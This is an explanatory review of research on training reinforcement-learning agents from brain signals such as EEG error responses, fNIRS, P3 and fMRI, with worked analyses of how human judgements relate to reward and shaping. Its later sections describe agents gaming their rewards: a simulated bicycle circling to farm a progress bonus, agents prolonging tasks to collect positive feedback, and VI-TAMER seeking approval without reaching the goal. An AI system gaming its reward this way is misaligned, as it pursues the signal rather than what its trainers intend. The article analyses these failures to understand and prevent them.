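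Luo and colleagues trained agents on both kinds of feedback, and the agents trained on brain responses did worse. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, the study used four simulated robots that are common tests for learning algorithms, with three people watching each. A model learned to predict the trainers' error responses and then supplied the reward, as in other methods that let the trainer leave early. The decoder was right about 70% of the time. For every person and every robot, the agent earned less than one trained on people's explicit judgements of its behaviour, which Luo and colleagues call human queries. Luo and colleagues say that more EEG trials improved the results, but Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues found it unclear how the comparisons were made.

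For someone who can comfortably press a key, there is little reason yet to expect better results from EEG than from key presses. Someone who can't may have no other way to give the agent feedback. Experiments that compare EEG with a random or sparse-reward baseline are closer to that person's situation, but almost all of the participants have been healthy.

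## Can other brain signals carry preferences?

Researchers have trained agents from at least four brain signals besides the error response: slow changes in blood oxygen, the response to a surprising event, signs of interest in an object, and EEG recorded while people read. Agents trained with each signal have beaten at least one baseline. But none of the decoders learned from labels of what the participants themselves liked, and in all four experiments the agent learned with nobody watching it.

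| Signal | What participants did | What the labels recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen (fNIRS) | Watched or steered a simulated robot arm | How good each action was by the standard of near-optimal policies |
| Surprise (EEG) | Drove a simulated car | Whether the driver's brain response was large |
| Interest (EEG, pupils and gaze) | Counted objects of an assigned kind | Whether an object was of that kind |
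| Reading (EEG and gaze) | Read sentences from film reviews | Whether a sentence was positive |

### Blood oxygen

The fNIRS experiment came closest to the usual arrangement, in which a person watches an agent and judges it. Santaniello and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and place a block. They used the Tufts recordings of 21 people who had watched such an arm, steered it with a controller, or done both.

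These recordings pair each moment of brain activity with the arm's state, action and reward. The new arm first practised on its own until its success rate reached a chosen level, which could be zero. The software then fed it all the recorded experiences, after which the arm resumed practising. A decoder labelled each recorded action, and the software used the label to adjust the Q-value, the replay priority, the reward, or all three. The baseline arm received the same recorded experiences without these adjustments, so both arms benefited equally from the extra examples. This makes it a stronger baseline than most in the EEG experiments.

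Changing the Q-values helped most, changing the priorities helped modestly, and changing the reward helped little or not at all. Changing all three at once helped about as much as changing the Q-values alone. These results come from five training runs per condition. The brain signal helped most when the arm received the recordings at the very start. It still helped somewhat when the arm received them at a success rate of 20%, but not later.

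Santaniello and colleagues suggest that changing the Q-values works best because it influences the policy most directly. Their learning algorithm may also have made changing the reward less effective. They trained the arm with hindsight experience replay, which reuses a failed attempt as if the goal had been wherever the block ended up. The software normally recalculates the reward for the new goal, which would erase any adjustment from the brain signal. If that happened here, changing the reward might still work with other algorithms.

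The arm learned faster from recordings of people watching it than from recordings of people steering it. The difference is probably due more to the arm's actions than to the brain signals. About half of the actions in the watching condition came from a near-optimal policy, while the people who steered were not experts and often failed.

To check that the brain signal was responsible for the gains, the researchers randomly flipped some of the two-class decoder's labels. As they flipped more labels, the condition with adjusted Q-values lost its advantage. The condition with adjusted rewards had shown little advantage to begin with, and it hardly changed. Santaniello and colleagues conclude that the improvements came from the brain signal rather than a side effect of the method.

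Another of their results complicates this. When they flipped half of the labels, performance fell to about the level of the three-class decoder, which still beat the baseline in most conditions with recordings of people watching. If both hold in the same conditions, part of the gain over the baseline remained even though the labels carried no information. This may be because the formula adds a typical Q-value for the labelled class. If the typical values for good and bad actions don't cancel out, even random labels shift the Q-values up or down on average, which could affect learning.

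The noise test also can't show how the decoder got its labels right. The researchers trained each decoder on "all available participant data" and don't mention holding any recordings back. They then used the decoder to label recordings from the same dataset, so it had probably learned from many of them. If it had partly memorised those recordings, it would reproduce the researchers' own labels, and randomly flipping these would do as much damage as flipping labels read from the brain.

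The effect could be large. In the earlier classification study, Santaniello and colleagues used 60% of the data for training. If the decoder classified 95% of those examples and 70% of the rest correctly, it would be right 85% of the time overall ($0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.70$). The arm would then receive much better feedback than a score of 70% on new data suggests.

A stricter test would train the decoder on 20 people and use it on the 21st. There is little reason to expect this to work well, since the decoders in the classification study did hardly better than guessing on new people. Training an agent directly on the researchers' labels would also help show how much a perfect decoder could add.

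Even a perfect decoder would only have reproduced those labels. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed participants' judgements would agree with a near-optimal policy. A participant who preferred a slow, careful arm to a fast one could not have expressed that preference.

### Surprise on the road

The P3 is a positive peak in the EEG that appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a rare or unexpected event. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used it to teach a simulated car to avoid collisions.

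The researchers recruited 32 people but analysed only 20, because the others felt motion sick or did not engage enough with the task. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They followed a car that braked without warning every 4 to 7 seconds. They knew another car was close behind, so they couldn't simply hang back. In comparison sessions, a program controlled the speed and participants only steered.

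The P3 was much larger when participants had to do the braking themselves. Its peak tended to come later when they braked later, but this link was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The signal therefore seems to depend on the effort of responding as well as on surprise.

The researchers called a response "high" if its peak-to-peak size exceeded 1.7 microvolts, a threshold that split the braking events roughly in half. They trained a small neural network to predict from three successive images of the road whether a driver's response would be high. It was right 82% of the time. The network could then supply a prediction for every step of the car's training, so the researchers no longer needed anyone's EEG.

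This solves the shortage of labels, but the feedback no longer reflects the individual. The network receives only the road scene as input, so its prediction for a given scene is the same whoever is in the car. The accuracy figure may also be too high for new drivers. According to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, the researchers split the EEG data into training and test sets at random, so the same people could appear in both.

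The car's reward combines the prediction with several ordinary terms:

$$r_t = -\hat{p}(s_t) + g(s_t) - 100\,[\text{collision}] - [\text{standing still}]$$

Here $\hat{p}(s_t)$ is the predicted probability of a high response, and each square bracket equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The term $g(s_t)$ scores the gap, in seconds, between the car and the one in front. A gap between one and two seconds earns that number of points, and any other gap loses points. For example, at a gap of 1.5 seconds, the car earns $1.5 - 0.1 = 1.4$ points if the scene looks calm and $1.5 - 0.9 = 0.6$ if it looks alarming. The reward therefore favors avoiding alarming scenes before anything goes wrong, whereas an error response arrives only after the mistake.

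The researchers chose to put a minus sign in front of $\hat{p}$ because they wanted to penalise situations that demand effort from a driver. This is sensible for emergency braking, but the participants never judged whether the situations were good or bad.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the car in two tasks, following a braking car and turning left across traffic, in simulated towns where it had not trained. The driving score runs from 0 to 100. It combines how much of the route the car completes with a penalty for each collision:

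| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety constraint | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Human guidance added to the stored experiences | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| Imitation of human drivers as a starting point | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reward learned from people's choices between clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
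| Reward with the predicted P3 | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The predicted P3 gave the highest average in both tasks, but each average comes from only five training runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations across those runs, the gain of 63 points over plain reinforcement learning in emergency braking is nearly four times its standard error of about 16, which is good evidence of an improvement. The lead of 13 points over the reward learned from clips is smaller than its standard error of about 22, so it could easily be due to chance. In the left-turn task, the gain over plain reinforcement learning is 12 points, with a standard error of about 10.

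Even these estimates are uncertain, because the meaning of the ± figures is unclear. The share of the route completed in emergency braking is reported as 85 ± 43. Five scores between 0 and 100 that average 85 can't have a standard deviation above about 40, so either this figure is a mistake or the ± stands for something other than a standard deviation.

The comparison with clips is still valuable because few experiments have compared brain signals with deliberate human feedback. Three people made 2,000 choices between pairs of two-second clips, which took about 10 hours. Zhuang and colleagues present EEG as a way to avoid this slow work, but the braking task took about 8 hours of driving, with 20 participants each driving four sessions of about 6 minutes. That total excludes the time to fit the electrodes and the sessions of the 12 people whose data the researchers left out.

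It is also unclear whether the car needed brain data. The network may only have learned to recognise when the car in front is close and slowing down. The simulator already provides that car's distance and speed, so a programmer could write a similar penalty by hand. The researchers did not compare the predicted P3 with such a penalty, or with a network trained on shuffled P3 labels.

### Signs of interest

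A self-driving car could use brain signals to learn a passenger's tastes and then, for example, slow down when it passes something the passenger would like to look at. In *Towards personalized human AI interaction* (2017), Shih, Jangraw and colleagues tried to build such a car, using data from an earlier experiment in which people travelled through virtual streets and looked at objects in the side alleys.

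Their decoder scored each object using the EEG from 0.1 to 1 second after the person's eyes landed on it, the person's pupil size over three seconds, and how long the person kept looking. The software marked objects with unusually high scores as interesting.

A computer-vision program then corrected these labels by comparing what the objects looked like. If the decoder had picked out nine pianos and a bicycle, for instance, the program would probably replace the bicycle with another piano. Finally, it extended the labels to similar objects that the person had never seen, so a few dozen brain responses could produce labels for objects across a whole city.

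For eight of the ten participants, the system found between 63% and 100% of the interesting objects and wrongly marked fewer than 3% of the others. For the remaining two, it marked almost everything as interesting, including 95% and 99% of the objects that weren't. Comparing the objects removes scattered errors, but if the initial labels are bad enough, it can spread the error to nearly every object.

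The simulated car drove behind another vehicle and could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It earned 1 point for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind and lost 10 for leaving that range. It also earned 3 points when an object marked as interesting was in view and lost 1 for any other object. If the system marks a certain kind of object as interesting with probability $p$, the average reward for having one in view is

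$$3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$$

For the participant with the best results, this comes to an average of 3.0 points for an interesting object and about −1.0 for an uninteresting one, so the car has a strong incentive to linger near the first and hurry past the second. For the participant with the worst results, the averages are 3.0 and about 2.96, so the car has almost no incentive to treat the two differently.

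On average, the trained car kept interesting objects in view about 20% longer than uninteresting ones. For the two participants with poor labels, it did not learn the preference. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, the car spent about the same time near both kinds of object.

But in this experiment, the researchers chose what each participant should be interested in. They gave each person a category of object to count before setting off, and the decoder learned to detect objects from that category. Someone told to count pianos would pay attention to pianos whether they liked them or not. To test the decoder on personal taste, the researchers would have to let people look around freely and later ask them which objects they had enjoyed.

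The car's task was also easier than it sounds. Its map showed the interesting objects at one brightness and the others at another, according to their true category. The car therefore only had to learn which brightness earned more points, without having to recognise objects such as pianos.

No one rode in the car while it trained, either. Shih and colleagues thought it unreasonable to make a person sit through so many hours of driving, so they simulated the feedback from each participant's rates of correct and false detection. Each time an object came into view, the software drew a random number to decide whether the car got the right reward, so the errors averaged out over many trips. But in a real system, a piano the decoder missed would keep the wrong label until someone corrected it.

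### Reading as a source of preference labels

Companies that train language models often pay people to choose the better of two answers. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, investigated whether EEG recorded while people simply read could supply these choices.

The study used existing recordings of 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews while researchers tracked their eye movements and recorded their EEG. For each word, the software extracted 840 numbers from the EEG recorded while the reader's eyes rested on it. The participants read one sentence at a time and tried to tell whether it was positive, negative or neutral. They never compared two sentences or said which they preferred.

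Harada and Oseki created the preferences afterwards by pairing positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and always treating the positive sentence as the preferred one. The sentiment labels came from an existing collection of reviews, so a reader who enjoyed a scathing review and was bored by a positive one would still count as preferring the positive one.

Their decoder was an 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3, which they adapted to output a score $s$ instead of a next word. For each pair, training minimised

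$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

This loss is about 0.31 if the chosen sentence scores one point higher and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training pushes the scores towards the right order. The model received the text of each sentence as well as the EEG. To find out what the EEG added, the researchers also trained it on text alone, and on text with random numbers in place of the EEG. They tested two versions of the model, and the figures below are the share of pairs that each put in the right order:

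| Input | Llama 3 | Llama 3, trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the decoder's accuracy therefore came from the text. Adding EEG raised accuracy by only about three or four pairs in every hundred. The researchers did not test EEG alone, so we can't tell how well the decoder would work without the text.

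The random numbers rule out the explanation that any additional input would have helped. But real EEG could be useful without revealing any feeling about the sentence. The software cut the signal according to how long the reader looked at each word, so the resulting numbers may partly reflect which words were long, unusual or hard to read. A better test would be to give the decoder either the eye movements without the EEG or the EEG that the same person produced while reading a different sentence. The researchers also divided the data by sentence, not by reader, so the results don't show whether the decoder would work for anyone other than the twelve readers.

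Next, Harada and Oseki used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a much smaller and older language model, to write positive film reviews. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a language model from pairs of texts without first training a separate reward model. For a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

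where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly each pair counts. If training has made the preferred text twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the square bracket equals $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 at the start to about 0.63. Wrong labels do harm here in the same way as they do elsewhere: if the decoder reverses a pair, the model becomes more likely to produce the worse text.

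GPT-4o and a separate sentiment classifier both rated the trained model's reviews as more positive than the original model's. The researchers then compared different kinds of feedback on the same 506 pairs, the most they could build from the sentences that people had rated by hand. The model trained with EEG did about as well as the one trained on human ratings, or slightly better.

However, the model trained on labels from text alone did about as well, so it is hard to credit the EEG with the result. This also weakens the argument that EEG saves effort, because a text-only decoder can label any number of new sentences without human help, while the EEG decoder needs someone to wear an electrode cap and read each one.

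The task rewarded only positive text, so when Harada and Oseki gave the trained model the opening of a negative review, it often changed direction and ended with praise. That is the right behaviour for this task, but few readers would want it from a model meant to write film reviews. The researchers chose the task because it is a standard test for this kind of training, and they don't claim that the method works for more open-ended writing.

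### Could fMRI do better?

fMRI reaches the basal ganglia, which play a central part in the dopamine theory of error responses. In principle, that could give a decoder more direct access to how the brain evaluates what it sees. But the signal is slow.

A Yale experiment led by Erica Busch and Nicholas Turk-Browne gives an idea of how fast such a system can run. It appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* on 9 June 2026, according to DigiconAsia's *Researchers develop fast non-invasive brain-computer interface using brain geometry* (2026). Healthy adults first used a joystick to guide a character through a virtual arena while a scanner recorded brain areas involved in navigation. In three later sessions, they steered the character with their brain activity alone. The software received a new brain image every two seconds and turned it into a command for the character, according to The Brighter Side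 of News' *New brain-computer interface lets users control a video game with their thoughts*.

In the preprint *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry*, researchers used the first session to map the patterns of activity that each person's brain normally produced. They then tried three ways of translating brain activity into movement. One followed the strongest of the person's usual patterns, another followed a weaker one, and the third required activity outside the usual range. Participants learned to steer with the first two, and needed less than an hour of training for the easiest. They could not learn to steer with the third in the same amount of time. The researchers conclude that the natural structure of brain activity limits what people can learn to do with a brain-computer interface.

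Participants in the Yale study used their brain signals to steer through a virtual arena, not to evaluate what they saw. The researchers solved the problem of finding patterns that people can learn to produce on purpose, but that problem matters less for implicit feedback. A decoder of approval would have to find a pattern that already appears when someone likes what they see, and success at steering is no evidence that such a pattern is easy to find.

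The two-second loop is also of limited advantage for training an agent, because the blood response in each image can lag behind the brain activity by up to eight seconds. Someone steering a character can see the delay and learn to allow for it, but someone judging an agent can't. The simplest solution is to have the agent wait about eight seconds between actions. At that pace, 100 judgements would take 13 minutes, and the 1,000 labels that Akinola and colleagues collected with EEG in 25 minutes would take more than two hours in the scanner.

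The system that tuned visual stimuli with real-time fMRI shows that a learning algorithm can use the scanner's output as its reward. Before using that output to train an agent on a person's judgements, researchers would have to show that it tracks the person's approval of the agent's actions.

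## What does a momentary like or dislike say about the reward the trainer intends?

Even if the decoder never made a mistake and the agent received the trainer's exact judgement of every move, the agent would still have to interpret that judgement. Approval could mean that the move achieved something, that it led somewhere promising, that it was better than the agent's usual choice, or that no other move would have been better. Each meaning corresponds to a different quantity in reinforcement learning, and an agent that mistakes one for another can learn the wrong behaviour.

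### Four readings of one judgement

For example, a task might have only two positions, A and B. In A, the agent can stay or go right to B. In B, it can go left to A or go right, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. No other move earns a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to always go right. From B, this earns 1 immediately, so $V(B) = 1$. From A, it earns the same reward one move later, so $V(A) = 0.9$.

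A trainer who wants the agent to earn this reward could still score the four moves in different ways:

| Move | Immediate reward | Long-run value | Advantage over an agent that moves at random | Advantage over the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.81 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Right from A | 0 | 0.90 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Left from B | 0 | 0.81 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Right from B | 1 | 1 | +0.21 | 0 |

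A like or dislike could be an **immediate reward**, meaning that the trainer scores only what the move itself achieved. Using the decoded signal in place of a programmed reward assumes this, but people rarely seem to judge this way. In the EEG experiments, volunteers responded when a cursor stepped away from its target, although the step itself carried no penalty. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) also cites behavioural evidence that trainers do not typically give one-step rewards.

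**Long-run value.** According to Zhang and colleagues, TAMER ("training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement") assumes that the trainer has a good policy in mind and scores a move by how well things would go if the agent made it and then followed that policy. The score already takes the future into account, so a TAMER agent doesn't need to add up scores over time. This is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.

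A like or dislike may reflect a move's **advantage over the current policy**, meaning how much better or worse it is than what the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH ("convergent actor-critic by humans"), which is based on this assumption. The trainer can't see the agent's policy and has to estimate it from the moves so far.

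In one reading, a like or dislike expresses the move's **advantage over the best policy**, which is how it compares with the best move available. The best move then scores 0 and every other move scores less, so a perfect trainer shows only dislikes. An error-related potential likewise signals only disapproval. If this reading is right, a decoder that detects only errors misses no praise.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue for this last reading when people choose between two clips. Suppose the agent loses a point at every step, and both clips last two steps. In one the agent heads straight for the goal, and in the other it wanders off. It loses two points in each, so a trainer who only added up rewards would be indifferent, yet most people would surely prefer the first. In earlier work, some of the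 same researchers found that a model based on this reading fitted a dataset of human choices better than one based on total reward.

Each reading calls for a different learning rule. If the trainer reports immediate rewards to a TAMER agent, both moves in A score 0, and the agent has no reason to leave. If the trainer reports long-run values and the agent adds them up as rewards, finishing from B earns 1 but moving back and forth between A and B forever earns about 8.5, so the agent never finishes, even though every judgement it received was correct.

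### Feedback depends on how good the agent already is

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge a move by itself or against the agent's past behaviour. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed how it behaved. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

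The worker then watched three attempts and scored every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The first two attempts matched the dog's reputation. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all the workers scored exactly the same first step:

| Earlier behaviour | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
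| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised a step when it was taken by a dog that used to trample the green squares, but disapproved of the same step when the other dogs took it. This is evidence against interpreting feedback as a fixed score for a move, whether that score is immediate reward, long-run value under the trainer's ideal policy, or advantage over the best policy.

But the results don't fit advantage over the current policy either. A dog that had always taken the alright route was doing what it usually did, so its advantage was zero, yet workers gave it −18.3 on average. They were also no harsher on the good dog, whose behaviour had become worse; the small difference between the two dogs was not statistically significant. The workers seem to have compared each dog's route with both its past behaviour and the best route, and to have forgiven a poor route only when it was an improvement.

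The judgement of the robot arm's move can change sign as the arm learns. Its direct route to the cup was worth 0.81 and its detour around the bottle 0.656. Suppose the arm can also push straight into the bottle, which never gets it the cup and is worth 0. If the arm nearly always hits the bottle, its position is worth almost nothing, and a move onto the detour has an advantage of nearly +0.66. Once it reliably takes the direct route, the same move has an advantage of about −0.15. A trainer can therefore guide an agent towards good behaviour by approving of each improvement and then disapproving of the same move once the agent can do better.

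Praise should also fade as the agent improves. In the two-position task, going right from B has an advantage of +0.21 when the agent moves at random. If the agent always goes right, the advantage is 0 because that move is what it normally does. Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that the trainers may have been getting tired. The dog experiment avoids this problem because it compares trainers at the same point in the session.

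All of this evidence comes from people who chose their feedback deliberately. An error response might be more or less sensitive to the agent's history than deliberate feedback is. The dopamine theory links the response to the temporal-difference error, which suggests that it depends on what the trainer expected. On average, that error equals the action's advantage over the current policy if the values used to compute it are accurate, and MacGlashan and colleagues base COACH on this link. But in the dopamine theory those values are the trainer's own expectations, which may be wrong. The dog experiment could be repeated with an electrode cap, by showing people the same move by agents they believe to be bad, mediocre or good and testing whether the error response changes.

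### Learning from a comparison

Policy-gradient algorithms, a standard family of learning methods, make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. They normally have to estimate the advantage from past rewards. COACH uses the trainer's feedback, $f$, in its place:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction of change that makes action $a$ more likely. Suppose one number controls the choice in A, with $\pi(\text{right}) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the agent goes right half the time. With a learning rate of 1, one like for going right raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. One dislike for staying has the same effect. Feedback of 0 leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so a trainer can stop giving feedback once the agent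 behaves well.

When a trainer praises an action less over time, a TAMER agent can wrongly learn that the action has become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying by the ball, which gave that action a very high score, and then taught it to approach the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, and they rewarded it once. It then drove forward, because the single reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

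COACH also learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. However, the only trainer was one of the paper's researchers, who knew what kind of feedback COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) later extended COACH to a neural network that learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw images, with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

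Nobody knows in advance how a trainer will judge, so Shah and colleagues looked for one algorithm that works with several kinds of feedback. Their algorithm, E-COACH, credits each judgement to the latest move and to all earlier moves in the same attempt, discounting later judgements. If the trainer reports immediate rewards, the amounts credited to a move add up to the return, as in ordinary policy-gradient learning. If the trainer reports advantages over the current policy, the later judgements average out to zero, because a policy can't be better or worse than itself on average. This leaves only the judgement of the move itself, which is the quantity the algorithm uses.

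They prove that E-COACH converges under both kinds of feedback, and also when the trainer gives 1 for the move they would have made and 0 for any other. Convergence here means that the policy settles at a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the best policy. The proofs assume perfectly consistent judgements, and the proof for right-or-wrong feedback also assumes that the algorithm gets close to the best policy for that feedback.

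The original COACH leaves out the discount factor $\gamma$, so it can make the wrong choice. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, going left earns 4 points immediately and 10 on the next move, while going right earns 10 immediately. Going right is better if $\gamma$ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1 and goes left. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning both did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards, as expected, and had difficulty with advantages.

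### An advantage is a reward plus shaping

The advantage over the best policy, $A^*$, is easier to analyse than the advantage over the current one because it doesn't change as the agent learns. It is also what the current-policy advantage turns into once the agent behaves perfectly. Writing out its definition gives

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a position under the best policy. The first term is the intended reward. The other two measure whether the move led to a better or worse position:

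| Move | Intended reward | Discounted value of the next position | Value of the current position | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| Right from A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Left from B | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | −0.19 |
| Right from B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two extra terms are a form of reward shaping, and they have the one mathematical form known to be safe in general. A simulated bicycle that Bahrpeyma describes shows why the form matters. Its programmers added a reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. The safe form gives every state $s$ a fixed number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. If a move to a better state adds a bonus, the move back subtracts at least as much, as long as no potential is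 negative.

Over a whole attempt, almost everything cancels. If the potential is 0 once the task is over, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping lowers the return of every route by an amount that depends only on where the agent started, so it can't change which route is best. With the potential set to $V^*$, the shaped reward is $A^*$. In the example, going straight from A to the exit has a return of 0.9 under the intended reward and 0 under $A^*$. Staying once and then going to the exit has a return of 0.81 under the intended reward and −0.09 under $A^*$. The first route is better by 0.09 under both rewards.

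Knox and colleagues prove that an agent that wrongly treats perfect $A^*$ feedback as a reward still learns the best behaviour. They add that it can learn very easily. Since the best move in every state scores 0, the agent can pick the highest-scoring move without planning ahead or being given the discount factor. In simulations on 100 small grids, Q-learning learned faster from an estimate of $A^*$ than from the true reward. This may help explain why treating human judgements as rewards often works, even though people don't seem to judge that way.

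### Many intended rewards produce the same judgements

The problem comes when someone tries to work backwards from the judgements to the reward. Choose any number $U(s)$ for each state, with 0 for the end of the task, and define

$$r_U(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + U(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')]$$

Every reward of this form has the same advantages as the original. With $U(A) = 0.9$ and $U(B) = 1$, the formula gives back the intended reward. With $U(A) = 1$ and $U(B) = 0$, it gives a very different one:

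| Move | First trainer's reward | Second trainer's reward | Judgement by either trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Right from A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left from B | 0 | −1.09 | −0.19 |
| Right from B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first trainer wants the agent to reach the exit. The second wants it to get from A to B and stay out of A, and gains nothing from the exit. Their judgements of these four moves are exactly the same, so no amount of feedback on the moves can distinguish the two trainers. A decoder that outputs only "like" or "dislike" leaves even more possibilities open, because its output doesn't show that going left from B is about twice as bad as staying in A.

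What the judgements leave out is the value of each state. The difference between two moves in the same state is

$$A^*(s,a_1) - A^*(s,a_2) = Q^*(s,a_1) - Q^*(s,a_2)$$

and $V^*(s)$ has dropped out. Likes and dislikes therefore rank the moves available in a state, but they don't reveal how good it is to be there. The best move scores 0 in both A and B, although B is the better place to be. Likewise, a trainer might approve of everything a robot arm does after it has knocked the cup onto the floor, because each move is the best way to recover. An attempt without a single dislike can still be a bad outcome from a bad start.

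### When the environment changes

As long as the environment stays the same, it doesn't matter which trainer the agent has, because both want it to go right every time. If someone opens a passage from A straight to the exit, the first trainer would want the agent to take it, because the reward would come one move sooner. The second would still want the agent to go to B, assuming the passage earns nothing on their scale. The old feedback alone isn't enough to determine which trainer the agent has.

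A change can also make the old feedback misleading. Suppose a repair swaps the agent's controls in A, so "right" now leaves it where it is and "stay" moves it to B. If the agent has stored each judgement with the command it gave, "right" still scores 0 and "stay" still scores −0.09, so it will repeat "right" and remain in A for ever. An agent with the intended reward would try both commands, discover that "stay" now leads to B and from there to the exit, and change its behaviour. The $A^*$ scores reflect the old environment. Knox and colleagues give this as one reason to learn a reward function, which may generalise better when the environment's dynamics change.

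A simple remedy in this case is to store judgements by what happened ("moved from A to B") instead of by the command. The swapped controls then cause no trouble, because shaping based on a potential is safe whatever the environment's dynamics. But this works only for transitions that the trainer has already judged. It would not help with the new passage, for which the agent has no judgement, whereas the rule "one point for reaching the exit" would cover it immediately.

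### A small bonus can stop the agent from finishing

A judgement also needs a zero point. A decoder might output −0.09 for a bad move and 0 for a good one, or 0.91 and 1. Either scale works for comparing moves, but on the second, every move earns a positive reward, so an agent that adds up its feedback can collect more by prolonging the task.

Add a constant bonus $c$ to the intended reward for every move. From B, going right earns $1 + c$ and ends the task. If the agent never finishes, it earns only the bonus, but for ever:

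$$c + 0.9c + 0.81c + \dots = \frac{c}{1 - 0.9} = 10c$$

Never finishing is better if $10c > 1 + c$, which means $c > 1/9$. The threshold is the same from A, where finishing earns $0.9 + 1.9c$. It is also the same if the agent learns from $A^*$ instead of the intended reward, because shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best. A bonus of 0.12 per move is therefore enough to stop the agent from ever collecting a reward of 1. A constant penalty has the opposite effect and can make an agent end a task in any way it can, including by crashing.

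A programmer introduces such a constant simply by choosing numbers for "error" and "no error":

- **−1 and 0.** With a perfect decoder, the best move always scores 0 and any other move costs a point. This meets Knox and colleagues' condition, so the agent learns the best behaviour.
- **0 and 1.** This adds a bonus of 1 to every move. From B, finishing earns 1. If the agent instead goes back to A and then right again, over and over, it earns a point for every second move, or about 4.7 in total, and so it never finishes.
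- **−1 and +1.** This is the most common rule in the EEG experiments. It works in the two-position task, because every step back costs as much as the next step forward earns. But suppose an exit is four good moves away, and a bad move on the last square sends the agent back to the start. Finishing earns about 3.4, while three good moves and a bad one, repeated for ever, earn about 5.8.

The second rule matches the right-or-wrong feedback in Shah and colleagues' proof. They argue that following the trainer's policy earns the largest possible total, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, but this sum has infinitely many terms. If a task ends when the agent succeeds, the points stop too, so following the policy may not earn the largest total. The rule is harmless if each attempt consists of a single choice, as when Kim and colleagues' robot responded to one gesture at a time.

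Poole and Lee describe VI-TAMER, a version of TAMER that ran into this problem with button presses. It added up the predicted feedback over future moves, not just the next one, which helped it cope when the layout of a grid changed. But people's feedback tends to be positive overall, so the agent learned to collect approval without reaching the goal. The researchers solved this by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so that arriving no longer cut off its future reward.

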